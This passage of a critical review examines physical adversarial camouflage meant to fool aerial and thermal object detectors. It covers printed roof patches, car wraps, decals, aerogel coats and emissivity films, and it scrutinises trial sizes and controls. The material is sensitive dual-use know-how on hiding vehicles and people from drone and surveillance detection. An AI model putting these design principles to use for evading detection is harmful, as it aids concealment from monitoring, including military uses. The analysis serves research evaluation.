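Focusing on a model at close range weakens the pattern by blurring parts of it. A lens opening 4 mm wide in front of a 1:24 model is equivalent to one almost 10 cm wide in front of a real car. If the camera focuses on a bumper 30 cm away, a point 20 cm further back blurs into a disc 2.7 mm across, equivalent to 6 cm on the real car. Errors in sticking the pattern onto the model scale up in the same way, so a seam 2 mm out of place corresponds to almost 5 cm. Some of these effects help the pattern and others harm it, so a result from a model can be too high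 or too low, and nobody can tell which without a full-size test of the same texture.

### How little a perfect score proves

If a pattern works with probability p in each photograph, independently of the others, it works in all of n photographs with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the lowest success rate that a perfect score leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Photographs, all successful | Lowest plausible success rate |
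|---|---|
| 3 (one style on COCO) | 37% |
| 5 (one style on LINZ) | 55% |
| 15 (the whole projector test) | 82% |
| 24 | 88% |
| 50 | 94% |
| 299 | 99% |

A pattern with a perfect score on 15 images could thus still fail on 18% of images in general. Demonstrating that a pattern works in 99% of frames, as Zhang and colleagues' hypothetical one does, would take 299 successes in a row. Even 82% is generous, because it pools two styles and two datasets whose success rates might differ. Using the attack success rate instead of AP avoids an unstable curve but doesn't make up for the small number of images.

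The same formula gives an upper limit on the success rate when every trial fails. Shrestha and colleagues printed their decal, put it on two die-cast cars and photographed each car with and without it in three kinds of light, producing 24 pairs. They calculated equivalent altitudes of 11.6 to 49 m from the size of the cars in the pictures. The decal failed in all 21 pairs within the altitudes they had simulated, so its true success rate is probably at most 13.3%. They concluded that they had detected no transfer from simulation to print, but that the test was too small to rule out a success rate as high as the simulated one.

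They also reported the three pairs they had left out because the camera was too close. Two of these were usable, and in one the car's score fell from 0.570 to 0.356, the only success of the session. Including the two usable pairs would make the result 1 success in 23 and raise the upper limit on the success rate to about 19%. The decal therefore rarely works, if at all, but the test can't distinguish a 1% success rate from a 10% one.

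Taking more photographs helps less than it seems to, because pictures taken a few degrees apart are close to duplicates, like neighbouring frames of a video. Lou and colleagues used 1,200 pictures of each texture, and R-PGA led ACTIVE by 4.4 points. If the pictures were independent, that lead would be about 2.4 standard errors, treating AP as the share of pictures in which the detector finds the car, and chance would seldom produce a gap that large. If they were equivalent to fewer than about 830 independent pictures, the lead would fall within the usual margin for chance. More pictures would also not show whether a second print, another model or a different camera gave the same result. Full-size trials have this problem too. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* reports a trial with 150 samples of a single Audi in each of three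 paint schemes.

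## Trials with full-size vehicles and real cameras

Trials that film full-size vehicles from the air are rare, because they require a car, a large print, a drone and permission to fly it. In one of the first, in Australia, Du, Chen and colleagues printed adversarial patches on coated paper, put them on or around three cars, and filmed the cars from a tenth-floor balcony and a drone. They concluded in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) that such attacks are a realistic threat.

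### Paper patches on three cars

The roof patch was an A0 sheet, 1,189 by 841 mm. The alternative was three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 m long and 20 cm wide, so that a driver could park inside the pattern without altering the car. Together, the strips cover almost twice the area of the roof sheet.

The balcony overlooked a side street from a height of 40 m, and the drone flew 60 m above a car park with about 400 spaces. The team attacked a YOLOv3 detector that they had trained on everyday photographs and then on overhead pictures of cars. They had full access to the detector and computed separate patterns for each site, using 780 photographs of the street and 500 of the car park. They then filmed the printed patches at 25 frames a second. They recorded 4,699 frames of the street with patches and 526 without, and 1,084 frames of the car park with patches and 1,042 without.

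Du and colleagues divided each car's average objectness score with the patch by its average score without it, so a ratio of 0.25 means that the score fell to a quarter of its unpatched value. The table compares these ratios with the team's results for pasted patches at the same sites. The last two columns show one minus the average reduction, which the team calculated car by car, so they are only roughly comparable with the results for printed patches.

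| Site, pattern and conditions | Grey car, printed | White car, printed | Blue car, printed | Computed pattern, pasted | Random colours, pasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, roof sheet, moving | 0.343 | 0.286 | | 0.288 | 0.710 |
| Street, roof sheet, parked in sun | 0.251 | 0.285 | | 0.288 | 0.710 |
| Street, roof sheet, parked in shade | 0.255 | 0.197 | | 0.288 | 0.710 |
| Street, strips, parked in sun | 0.429 | 0.748 | | 0.186 | 0.780 |
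| Car park, roof sheet, parked in sun | 0.509 | 0.746 | | 0.122 | 0.487 |
| Car park, roof sheet, parked in shade | | | 0.208 | 0.122 | 0.487 |

On the street, the printed roof sheet worked about as well as the digitally pasted one and far better than digitally pasted random colours. A car that scored 0.914 without a patch would average between 0.18 and 0.31 with one, well below the 0.5 threshold the team had used to find cars in its photographs.

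The car park results were much weaker. With the printed pattern, the grey car kept 51% of its score and the white car kept 75%, while pasted random colours had left 49%. Unpatched cars in the team's example image scored above 0.9, so the white car would still average about 0.67, and the detector would normally report it. The blue car kept 21% of its score, but it was the only car in shade and its score was visibly lower to begin with.

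The trials at both sites included the grey and white cars, parked in the sun with a patterned sheet on the roof. With the sheet on, the cars kept two to three times as much of their detection score from 60 m as from 40 m. The site, camera and pattern also differed between the two heights, so the comparison can't show which change weakened the attack.

Average scores also don't show how often the detector finds the car. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector would never report a car that scored 0.3 in every frame, but it would report a car in a third of the frames if it scored 0.9 in those and almost nothing in the rest. The average would be about 0.3 in both cases. Du and colleagues measured the share of frames above each threshold, but published it only as a chart and only for the roof sheets. They describe the reductions in score as 25% to 85%, although the largest in their table is 80%.

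The main weakness is that the study tested random colours only by pasting them in digitally, not by printing them on a sheet. The ratios for the street are still good evidence that the pattern mattered, because they are far below what random colours achieved digitally. The ratios for the grey and white cars in the car park are no evidence that it did.

### Eleven numbers in two papers

Woo and Lee report the same physical trial as Du and colleagues. The patch sizes, heights and car colours match, and so do all eleven ratios in Woo and Lee's table of printed results, which cites Du and colleagues. Woo and Lee's frame totals, 5,225 for the street and 2,126 for the car park, are the sums of Du's frame counts with and without patches.

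Others have counted these results twice. Shrestha and colleagues cite Woo and Lee as one of two independent studies that found printed patches weaker than pasted ones, and they think this makes a real gap more plausible. Du and colleagues had presented the same numbers as evidence that the attack transfers.

Woo and Lee's pasted tests are new, and their reductions in objectness are within five points of Du's for both the roof patch and the strips. They also used the strips to test different penalties on abrupt colour changes. The strips cut objectness by only 33% with no penalty, about 80% with a moderate penalty and 47% with a very heavy one. In this test, moderate smoothing made the attack stronger even before printing, although Woo and Lee present the penalty as a compromise between printability and strength.

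Their main conclusion, that strips work better when pasted into images digitally and roof patches work better when printed, rests on two cars parked in the sun, both of which support it. On the white car, however, the printed strips reduced the detection score to 75% of its original value, about the same as random strips did in the digital test, so their pattern had probably lost nearly all its effect.

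### RAND's Jeep

Zhang and colleagues at RAND had much less success with a Jeep Wrangler. They drove it around a remote property with a few buildings, dense foliage and open high desert while a professional drone photographer filmed it from heights of up to 400 ft (122 m). They recorded 1,080-pixel video with and without patches, some of which were on the Jeep and others on the ground along its route.

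Hartnett and colleagues also tested printed patches against overhead detectors. The two publications very probably describe the same fieldwork and should count as one trial, because they share authors, a sponsor institution, a patch method, a detector design and a satellite dataset.

The team attacked three Faster R-CNN detectors. They had trained one on satellite images from the xView dataset, one on the overhead car pictures that Du's team also used, and one on RAND's own drone footage of a Humvee in the desert. They computed the patches with full knowledge of each model. The patches cut detection to nearly zero for all three models when pasted onto images from the models' training sets.

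On the real Jeep, the patches had an effect only up to about 100 ft (30 m). Zhang and colleagues attribute this limit to the camera no longer resolving the pattern clearly from higher up. Without patches, all three models put a box around the Jeep in most frames, although none had a "Jeep" class and the xView model often labelled it a building. With patches, the models drew incorrect boxes, and in the example frames from 100 ft they marked the Jeep as two separate objects.

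The pasted tests, with near-total success, and the field trials, with almost none, measured different things. The team scored the pasted tests by mean average precision, and because its patches tended to attract false boxes, a low score doesn't mean that the detector missed the vehicles. In the field, even the low-altitude effect did not conceal the Jeep, because an operator would still notice a vehicle split into two boxes.

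The scenery also differed between the two tests. Two of the three models were trained on satellite images of towns and suburbs, and the tests with pasted patches used those same images, but the field test took place in a desert. Printing, blur and the new surroundings could each have weakened the attack. Zhang and colleagues publish no frame counts or detection rates for the field test, so their account shows the direction of the result but not its size.

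### A Peugeot wrapped from bumper to bumper

In a March 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Di and colleagues from the Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology report testing a full-coverage texture on a real Peugeot 307. They describe the test as the first attempt to measure such a texture's effect on an actual vehicle.

The texture did not start out on a Peugeot. The team had computed it for another car model and had to adapt it in several steps:

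1. They matched the bonnet, doors, roof and boot of the two cars and aligned the direction of the pattern on each part.
2. They moved, rotated and scaled each part of the pattern separately, because the panels have different proportions.
3. They blended the seams between parts by keeping the pattern's local colour changes and adjusting the overall colours to meet at the edges.
4. They enlarged the result from roughly the size needed for a 1:24 model to full size, with a neural network that fills in fine detail.

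Each step could weaken the attack. Blending shifts colours, and the network adds detail that nobody optimised against a detector. The team checked the finished design for unprintable colours, then printed it on matte film because that reflects less sunlight than glossy film.

The researchers photographed the car outdoors with its front facing north, south, east and west in turn, walking around it at two distances. They also took pictures from a rooftop about two storeys up. That viewpoint is closer to a traffic camera's than to a drone's, so the results provide little evidence about detection from 40 m or more.

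The wrap made YOLOv5 miss the car more often and Faster R-CNN miss it less often. Di and colleagues attribute the loss of effectiveness to the transfer of the texture, interference from the surroundings and the strength of the detectors. Because they tested only one wrap on one car, they can't say how much each factor contributed.

The team photographed the bare car and the wrapped car a week apart, but turning the car to four headings partly makes up for this by reducing the influence of the sun's direction. The team also tested several detectors and published a result that makes its own texture look poor, which it would have had little reason to do if it were trying to promote its method. The finding that the effect shrank considerably is therefore more credible than the exact figures.

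### A decal in the printer's own colours

In September 2026, Shrestha and colleagues built the limits of printing, panel size and camera resolution into their search for a patch, and compared every result with a control. Most of the work is simulation, and the physical tests used die-cast model cars, but it is the most carefully controlled study of a printed patch for aerial views.

The team rendered ten vehicles in a simulated city and used seven of them to search for decal designs. The other three, a box truck and two pickups, supplied 2,534 test views from 19 to 63 m up. The main experiment compares two 2 m decals that differ only in the colours available to the search. For one decal, the search could use colours spaced evenly across the full range a screen can show. For the other, it could use only colours the team had measured from their own printer. They ran each search from three random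 starting points.

The team tested the decals on eleven models: six that label pixels by fixed class, four box detectors, and CLIPSeg. They ran CLIPSeg with three text prompts, making thirteen conditions in all. With the prompt "a vehicle seen from above", CLIPSeg found no vehicles even without a decal, so that condition yields no result. The table gives the percentage of vehicles found without a decal that each model missed with one. The control is an ordinary cargo-style design of the same size, and the computed figures are averages over the three searches.

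| Model | Ordinary decal | Computed, screen colours | Computed, printer colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 17.3 | 65.5 | 77.5 |
| FCN-R50 | 1.2 | 18.7 | 21.3 |
| SegFormer-B0 (used in the search) | 0.1 | 10.6 | 14.7 |
| SegFormer-B2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T | 1.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| UPerNet with Swin-T | 0.3 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | 32.6 | 55.3 | 43.4 |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | 37.0 | 53.6 | 41.4 |
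| RetinaNet detector (used in the search) | 3.4 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Faster R-CNN detector | 1.1 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| FCOS detector | 4.9 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| YOLOv8n detector | 3.7 | 6.2 | 4.4 |

In the team's main run, the computed decals raised the miss rates of the four box detectors by at most 2.6 percentage points over the ordinary decal. Shrestha and colleagues attribute between half and nine tenths of the detectors' misses to the mere presence of an object on the roof, though the share is about a third in their figures for Faster R-CNN. If a paper reported only that its decal hid 5% of vehicles from FCOS, most of that effect would come from having any object on the roof.

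An added object can also make a vehicle easier for a model to recognise. SegFormer-B0 often failed to recognise the plain body of the box truck as part of a vehicle. When the team put a grey square on the roof, the model outlined the truck more accurately in 96% of the views. The computed decal also improved the outline, but less than the ordinary decal did.

Tests with eleven more decals did not support the team's expectation that printer colours would help because they are duller and fewer, which pushes the search towards simpler patterns. Three palettes with the same number of colours, lightness and saturation as the printer's, but different hues, produced success rates on SegFormer-B0 from 3.5% to 13.6%. The particular colours a printer can mix therefore seem to matter, though the team ran only one search for each palette.

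The researchers also came close to publishing a false finding that the Swin-T model's design resists patches. Their first search aimed directly at Swin-T succeeded on only 0.5% of vehicles, but the rate rose to 5.9% after they changed how the search calculated its loss and chose its colours.

### Why 21 failures prove little

In the test on two die-cast vehicles, the printer-colour decal failed in all 21 pairs of photographs. That result is consistent with a true success rate of up to 13.3%, so it doesn't contradict the 12.1% rate for near-vertical views in simulation.

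If the simulated success rate held in print, the probability that all 21 pairs failed would be (1 − 0.121)²¹, or about 7%, which is low enough to raise some suspicion. However, the 21 pairs came from only seven camera poses, each repeated in different light. If pairs from the same pose always succeed or fail together, there are effectively seven trials, and the chance that all fail is 41%. The upper limit on the success rate then rises from 13.3% to about 35%. The true limit probably lies between these two values, because a change of light alters the picture somewhat.

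The choice of detector also made a positive result unlikely. The team tested the photographs on RetinaNet, one of the detectors that the decal hardly affected in simulation. In those simulations, the computed decal beat the ordinary one by less than two percentage points over all viewing angles. Ruling out an effect that small would take about 175 independent failures in a row, so the test had little chance of showing whether printing destroys the attack.

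The decal lowered RetinaNet's average confidence score by 0.024, but nearly all of that came from one pose, where the score fell by 0.150. In the other six poses, the average score changed by no more than 0.012 in either direction.

The photographs, taken indoors and on a driveway from almost directly above, show toy pickups with the decal on the cargo bed instead of the cab roof. Shrestha and colleagues say that nobody should cite their limit as evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors.

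### Why the trials disagree

The table sets the four physical tests side by side.

| | Du and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues (RAND) | Di and colleagues | Shrestha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Three cars | Jeep Wrangler | Peugeot 307 | Two die-cast vehicles |
| Pattern | A0 roof sheet, or strips on the ground | Printed patches on the Jeep and on the ground | Whole-body wrap | Decal equivalent to 2 m |
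| Camera height | 40 m and 60 m | Up to 122 m | Ground level and two storeys | Equivalent to 12–49 m |
| Detector | YOLOv3 | Three Faster R-CNN models | Several YOLO versions, Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
| Images in the digital test | Same street and car park | Detectors' training sets | Simulated views of another car | Simulated city |
| Physical comparison | Same cars without patches | Jeep without patches | Bare car a week earlier | Same pose without the decal |
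| Result | Score fell by 25% to 80% | Boxes disturbed below about 30 m | YOLOv5 missed 17%, up from 3.9% | No success in 21 pairs |

Du's and RAND's prints were both about 1.2 m wide, but Du's worked from 40 m and RAND's stopped working at about 30 m, so height and print size can't explain the difference. If RAND's drone had a lens with an 84-degree view, like the camera that Shrestha and colleagues simulated, its print would have been about 42 pixels wide at 30 m. Du's team trained their detector on pictures in which a pixel covers 15 cm, and Woo and Lee, following the same procedure, shrink every image to 256 by 256 pixels before detection. If Du's footage had a similar scale to the training pictures, the patch on the roof was much smaller, at about 8 by 6 pixels.

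What the patches were optimized to do better explains the difference. Du and colleagues optimized theirs to lower the highest objectness score in the image, which directly weakens the box around the car. With RAND's patches, the detector tended to place boxes on the patches instead, so they may well need more pixels.

Du's tests were also easier, because the team computed the patterns from photographs of the places where it later filmed and varied the rotation by only 20 degrees each way. Someone hiding a car in one parking space could prepare like this, but not someone driving across a region. Shrestha and colleagues found that patches made for a single picture worked much better than a universal one, even with printable colours. In that case they removed 26% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal, compared with 3% for the universal patch.

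Viewing angle has an effect in the same direction. In their simulation, the decal fooled SegFormer-B0 in 29% of the views within 10 degrees of vertical and in none beyond 60 degrees. Du's cameras looked down on the cars, while RAND's drone tracked a moving Jeep. Di's photographers mostly stood on the ground, although the Peugeot's wrap also covers its sides.

The teams also defined success differently. By Du's measure, a fall in confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 is a substantial effect, but Shrestha and colleagues would record it as a failure because 0.6 is still above their detection threshold of 0.5. Their results would probably disagree less if both teams published detection rates at several thresholds.

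None of the four teams tested a print in random colours on the vehicle as a control, although Du's digital tests suggest that random colours alone can halve a detector's confidence in a car. Printing a control on a second A0 sheet would have cost little compared with the drone flight.

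## Thermal camouflage tested against infrared detectors

A thermal camera on a drone records the heat radiation leaving a surface, so it does not need daylight and would hardly pick up the printed colours in the trials described so far. To lower an infrared detector's score, a designer has to change the temperature of parts of the surface or how strongly they radiate at a given temperature. Researchers have done both, but mostly to hide people, and very few have tried either method on a car.

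### What a thermal camera records

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates per square metre:

M = εσT⁴

Here T is the temperature in kelvin, σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴) and ε is the emissivity, from 0 to 1. An opaque surface also reflects the share of incoming radiation that it doesn't absorb, so a camera pointed at it receives

εσT⁴ + (1 − ε)σTₛ⁴

where Tₛ is the temperature of whatever the surface reflects, such as a wall, the road or the sky.

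*Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* puts the emissivity of aluminium at about 0.1 and that of a car's surface at about 0.8. Suppose a car bonnet and a strip of aluminium film on it are both at 40 °C, and their surroundings are at 25 °C. A perfect radiator would emit 545 W/m² at 40 °C and 448 W/m² at 25 °C. An infrared camera therefore receives 0.8 × 545 (emitted) + 0.2 × 448 (reflected) = 526 W/m² from the paint and 0.1 × 545 + 0.9 × 448 = 458 W/m² from the film. With its emissivity set to 1, the camera reads the paint as 37 °C and the film as 27 °C, although both are at 40 °C.

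For small temperature differences, the apparent temperature gap between two materials is roughly the difference in their emissivities times the difference in temperature between the surface and its surroundings, here 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 °C. If the bonnet cools to 25 °C, the gap closes and the film disappears from the image. A roof reflects the sky, and a clear sky radiates like a much colder object. Under a sky equivalent to −20 °C, a roof at 25 °C would read about 18 °C where it is painted and −14 °C where film covers it. The same film can therefore stand out on a roof and be nearly invisible on a door.

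The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the total radiation across all wavelengths, but thermal cameras record only one band, usually 8 to 14 micrometres (long-wave) or 3 to 5 micrometres (mid-wave). Ordinary paints of most colours emit about equally well in the long-wave band. Colour still has an indirect effect, because a black car parked in the sun gets hotter than a white one.

Thermal patterns also have to be simpler than printed ones. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Thermal Topology Collapse* that a thermal image has a single brightness channel and low resolution, and that heat spreads sideways and blurs fine detail. Researchers therefore usually pick one material, which gives one shade in the image, and use a computer to choose only its shape and position.

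### Insulation that hides body heat

Aerogel is a solid so full of tiny air pockets that little heat passes through it. When it is worn over a warm body, its outer face stays cool and looks dark to a thermal camera. Covering a person completely hides them from a detector less well than arranging blocks of aerogel in a computed pattern. In *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022) filmed five volunteers as they turned on the spot 3, 5 and 7 m from a camera. A fully insulated shirt lowered the average precision of the detector YOLOv3 by 22.8%, compared with 4.0% for ordinary clothing. Aerogel blocks lowered it by 28.3% in a random pattern and by 64.6% in a computed one.

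Insulation alone does little, perhaps because the wearer still appears as a dark human outline and their face and hands keep radiating. The random pattern had a little under half the effect of the computed pattern.

The computed pattern resembles a QR code. Each cell of a 20 by 20 grid either has insulation or doesn't, and the grid repeats across the cloth. The program searched for a pattern using randomly cut and bent pieces of the cloth, so that whatever part faced the camera would still lower the detector's score. From 5 m away, the shirt worked best from the front and back and worst from the side, where less of the pattern shows. It succeeded in over 80% of frames between 3 and 7 m, and its effect fell quickly beyond that.

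Wei, Yu and Huang (2023), in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, sought a patch that was simpler to make. Their method searches for a mask, a grid over the image in which 1 marks cells to cover with aerogel and 0 marks cells to leave unchanged. The search minimises the detector's highest score for a person, while penalising the area covered and values between 0 and 1 and rewarding cells that lie next to each other. Without the reward, the mask broke up into scattered grains that would be tedious to cut out. The scattered mask succeeded on 99.6% of test images, compared with 93.6% for the solid shape.

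The experiments also tested the effects of shape and position separately. Patches with the computed shape succeeded 59.7% of the time in random positions, and patches with other shapes succeeded 54.2% of the time in the computed position. Ordinary shapes in random positions never succeeded. These results apply to images the detector had handled with high confidence, and to patches fitted to a particular person in a particular image.

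On a real person 4 m away, the patch hid its wearer in 94.7% of frames from the front and 83.4% at 30 degrees to either side. The rate was 77.3% at 6 m, 76.7% when the person sat down and 87.7% outdoors. Each figure comes from about 200 frames of one 20-second clip in which the person moved very little, so the frames are nearly repeated measurements of a single scene. The developers of the car stickers checked the code and reported that it computes a new patch for each image. This limits practical use more than the drop with distance does, because a person who turns round would need a different patch.

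### A coat designed on a thermal model

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, dealt with different viewing angles the way other teams do for cars. They covered a three-dimensional model of a person and a coat with real thermal photographs. The coat had four versions, for day and night, indoors and outdoors, because the same cloth looks different to a thermal camera in each. They then searched for positions and rotations of 36 square pieces of insulation on the coat that would lower the YOLOv9 detector's score.

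Volunteers wore the finished coat at 3, 5 and 7 m from the camera. YOLOv9 missed them in 80.1% of cases indoors and 76.9% outdoors, compared with 26.5% and 23.0% for randomly placed squares and 7.1% and 8.4% for an ordinary coat. At 5 m, the miss rate stayed above 77% at all 11 angles tested around the full circle. The rate stayed above 78% from 3 to 8 m and fell quickly beyond that.

The squares sit inside the coat, so the coat looks ordinary to the eye. The paper attributes their visibility in thermal images to infrared passing through cloth. A more likely explanation, at least for most fabrics, is that the squares keep body heat from reaching the cloth over them, so it stays cooler.

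How long the effect lasts depends on the temperature difference between the squares and the body. Over five hours of wear, the success rate fell from 83.2% to 77.8%. On days hotter than about 30 °C, the squares approach body temperature and the pattern becomes faint. The researchers suggest this as a reason for the weaker outdoor results. Fog made little difference (74.6%, compared with 78.1% in sunshine), but there is little fog between the coat and the camera at a few metres. Crossing the arms over the chest lowered the rate for a standing person from 81.1% to 60.8%.

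The coat transferred poorly to other detectors when its pattern was made for YOLOv9 alone, hiding its wearer from the transformer-based detector DINO only 18.6% of the time and from YOLOv8 50.1% of the time. Designing the pattern against three detectors together raised these rates to 57.3% and 68.3%. Training YOLOv9 on such patterns lowered the simulated success rate only from 86.4% to 75.1%, but the team had limited patterned images to a tenth of the training set because more of them harmed detection of ordinary people.

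### Bulbs, heaters and cold packs

The earliest infrared attacks added heat instead of blocking it. According to *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool* (2026), a survey of attacks on thermal sensing, cheap boards of small light bulbs cut YOLOv3's AP for pedestrians by 34.5% in recorded video. Later designs put heating films into clothing, and *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* (2023) hid hot and cold blocks under it. Hu and colleagues shaped a single set of cold patches to work on any wearer and reported a 92.59% success rate in physical tests.

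Temperature patterns fade, however. Heaters need power, cold packs warm up, and heat leaks across the edges of the computer-generated pattern. Aerogel also relies on a temperature difference but needs no supply of heat or cold. A low-emissivity film can work at the same temperature as the surface beneath it, so its edges stay sharp.

### AdvDyn and electrically tuned emissivity

A fixed film has the same pattern against every background. *Controlling thermal emission with metasurfaces and its applications* (2024) notes that traditional thermal camouflage works only at specific background temperatures, and describes a layered graphene surface whose emission changes with the applied voltage. In *AdvDyn*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) combined this idea with an adversarial pattern. Most of them work at China's National University of Defense Technology. They present the method as a way to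 protect military assets, but tested it only on people.

Besides lowering the detector's confidence score, the search changes how the detector's middle layers respond to the person. It adjusts the patch until their filter responses over the person resemble those over the background and no longer resemble those for the same person without a patch. The resulting patch is a grid of 8 by 6 cells, each with either low or normal emission. A finer grid of 11 by 9 cells did 18% worse, and the clothing studies also found that more detail didn't help.

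The abstract's 95.59% success rate comes from digital tests on the team's own images. The 60.51% fall in AP reported beside it comes from a public set of street images, where the success rate was 81.18%. On the public set, the patch also transferred unevenly to other detectors. RetinaNet missed 85.8% of the people and the transformer DETR missed 49.5%, but YOLOv8 missed only 24.0%.

For the physical tests, the team made fixed patches from aluminium foil and insulating tape, as well as the tunable device, which has an array of 24 cells. A voltage of ±2.5 V changes each cell's emissivity by 0.32. The table shows how often the detector missed the wearer outdoors.

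| Patch on the wearer | Among vegetation | In a city |
|---|---|---|
| Foil, one general pattern | 82.42% | 52.78% |
| Foil, pattern for vegetation | 91.18% | 31.03% |
| Foil, pattern for the city | 68.57% | 80.43% |
| Tunable array, pattern for vegetation | 82.35% | 41.67% |
| Tunable array, pattern for the city | 68.63% | 56.25% |

In their abstract, Chen and colleagues report a success rate of up to 91.55% for dynamic patches across vegetation and city scenes, but the highest figure in their results for those scenes is 91.18%, for fixed foil. They also report that switching patterns gained 13% to 15%, but this compares the tunable array's right pattern for a scene with its wrong one. With the right pattern for each scene, the array only matched the general foil patch among vegetation and beat it by 3.5 points in the city.

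This result reflects the hardware more than the idea. Matching the pattern to the scene can matter a great deal. In the foil tests in the city, the figure was 80% for the city pattern and 31% for the vegetation pattern. The array has half as many cells as the foil design, and in simulation a grid that coarse had already lowered performance by about 7 points. Its contrast is also low. The team measured an apparent difference of 2 to 3 °C between the cells in their two states. By the simple rule above, a change of 0.32 in emissivity gives that much contrast only if the array is 6 to 9 °C warmer than its surroundings.

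Chen and colleagues built a patch that can show different patterns on command, but it doesn't choose the pattern itself. They leave sensing the background and switching within milliseconds to future work.

The studies also used different detection thresholds (0.3 for AdvDyn, 0.5 for the single aerogel patch and 0.7 for the clothing), so the designs can't be ranked by their success rates.

### What changes on a vehicle

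Unlike a person, who is warm all over and stays at nearly the same temperature, a car has separate heat sources that change by the hour. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) lists engines, exhausts, tracks and sun-heated structures as cues that can reveal a painted or vegetation-covered vehicle. It also notes that special coatings can reduce the thermal contrast.

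The engine warms the bonnet within minutes and keeps it warm after the driver leaves. Most of the fuel's energy ends up as heat, which has to escape through the radiator and the exhaust, so insulation over the bonnet can move the hot area but can't remove it. An exhaust pipe at 300 °C radiates nearly 14 times as much as the same pipe at 25 °C. The hot pipe's radiation peaks at about 5 micrometres, compared with about 10 for a surface at 25 °C, so the pipe stands out more in a mid-wave camera than in a long-wave one. Chen and colleagues list the lack of a mid-wave design as a limitation of their patch. Flexing heats the tyres and friction heats the brakes, and both lie outside the panels that a film or pattern usually covers.

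Thin metal panels heat quickly in the sun and cool quickly after dark, often to below the temperature of the road, which can reverse the contrast of an emissivity pattern. If a door is at 10 °C and the ground and walls around it are at 15 °C, the paint appears to be about 11 °C and aluminium film about 14.5 °C. A film that made a dark patch on the door in the afternoon therefore makes a light one at night. On a roof under a clear sky, the film would stay dark.

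### The one test on real cars

*Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, from the Tsinghua University group that made the aerogel shirt and coat, provides the full-size evidence. The group built a thermal model of a Mercedes-Benz A200L from photographs taken with the engine running. Every sticker has the same shade in the image, so the search could change only the outline and position of five shapes on the bonnet, roof, doors and rear. It treated each shape as the shadow of a three-dimensional object and altered the object, which allowed more freedom than moving the outline directly.

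The table gives the share of cars that the detector Faster R-CNN missed.

| Test | Computed stickers | Random shapes | No stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 96.31% | 18.26% | 2.10% |
| 1:24 model, warmed with hot water | 84.86% | 35.37% | 19.08% |
| Real cars, engine running | 91.49% | 6.21% | 0.66% |
| Real cars, engine off for an hour | 88.42% | 5.72% | 1.86% |

This is one of the best-controlled results for any physical camouflage on a vehicle. Random stickers made from the same film had little effect on the real cars. In simulation, the computed stickers also did 37 to 70 points better than random ones on six detectors not used in the search. The margin was smallest on YOLOv3, which random shapes already fooled half the time.

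The test covered a narrow range of conditions. The team filmed one black and one white car of the same type in open and underground car parks, on a sunny day of about 25 °C. The cars were probably stationary or nearly so, so the test did not cover tyres and brakes warmed by driving. An hour after its engine is switched off, a car on such a day is still likely to be warmer than much of its surroundings. A car that had stood overnight would be a harder test, because the contrast may vanish or reverse. Rain or mud on the film could also hide the pattern, because both emit strongly at these wavelengths.

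For aerial detection, the low camera height in the physical tests is a bigger limitation. The simulation covered elevation angles up to straight overhead, at distances of 1 to 8 m, but the camera filming the real cars stood on a tripod 1 to 2 m high. The only physical views from above were of the model car on a turntable.

The detector's training images were 640 pixels wide and came from a thermal camera with a 13 mm lens. If the camera's pixels are 17 micrometres apart, as is usual for that model, one pixel covers about 1 cm at 8 m, and a car 4.6 m long spans about 440 pixels. From a drone at 120 m, one pixel covers 16 cm, so the car spans 29 pixels and a sticker a metre wide spans six. A longer lens would bring back some of the detail, but no test has shown that the pattern works from that height with either lens.

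Wei and colleagues came closer to an aerial test in one respect, by attacking a detector for vehicles in aerial images. The detector missed the vehicle with the aerogel patch in 696 of 750 video frames (92.8%), while an unpatched vehicle beside it remained visible. According to *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, however, these were model cars with no engine to heat them. When the Tsinghua group applied the same method to its simulated Mercedes, Faster R-CNN missed 15.0% of the cars, fewer than with random shapes. The group had a stake in its own method doing better, and a technique that fits a patch to each image was bound to do worse when one pattern had to work from every angle.

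None of these studies flew a thermal camera over a patterned vehicle, and none put a pattern on an actual aircraft or military vehicle. TNO's infrared test included a T-72 tank, but the pattern was added to the video frames. *MEC-Patch* (2026), which targets visible and infrared cameras together, uses drone images of vehicles taken by day and night. These images show vehicles from a realistic viewpoint and at a realistic size, but they record each vehicle's temperature only at the time the image was taken, and a patch pasted into the image doesn't warm or cool with the vehicle.

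## Whether patterns that fool detectors can also escape human notice

The thermal coat looks ordinary because its insulating squares sit on the inside. A pattern aimed at ordinary cameras must be visible, because the colours that mislead the detector are the same colours that people see. Optimising a pattern without colour limits tends to produce strong, clashing colours, and restricting them can weaken the attack. When Adhikari and colleagues penalised colourfulness in their aircraft patch, the patch lost most of its effect.

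A pattern can escape human notice in two ways: people may not see the vehicle, or they may see it but find nothing odd about its paint. A van in woodland camouflage parked between shipping containers is easy to see, but nobody would suspect that a computer had chosen the pattern to fool a detector. Papers on inconspicuous patterns often claim that people will not notice the vehicle, but test only whether its paint looks natural.

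A garish pattern has little downside if it fools the software that screens the footage and people check only what the software flags. It is a bigger problem if a drone pilot watches the video live, or if people on the ground report what they see. Whoever runs the detector can also add a second one that detects the patterns themselves.

### A detector trained to find patches

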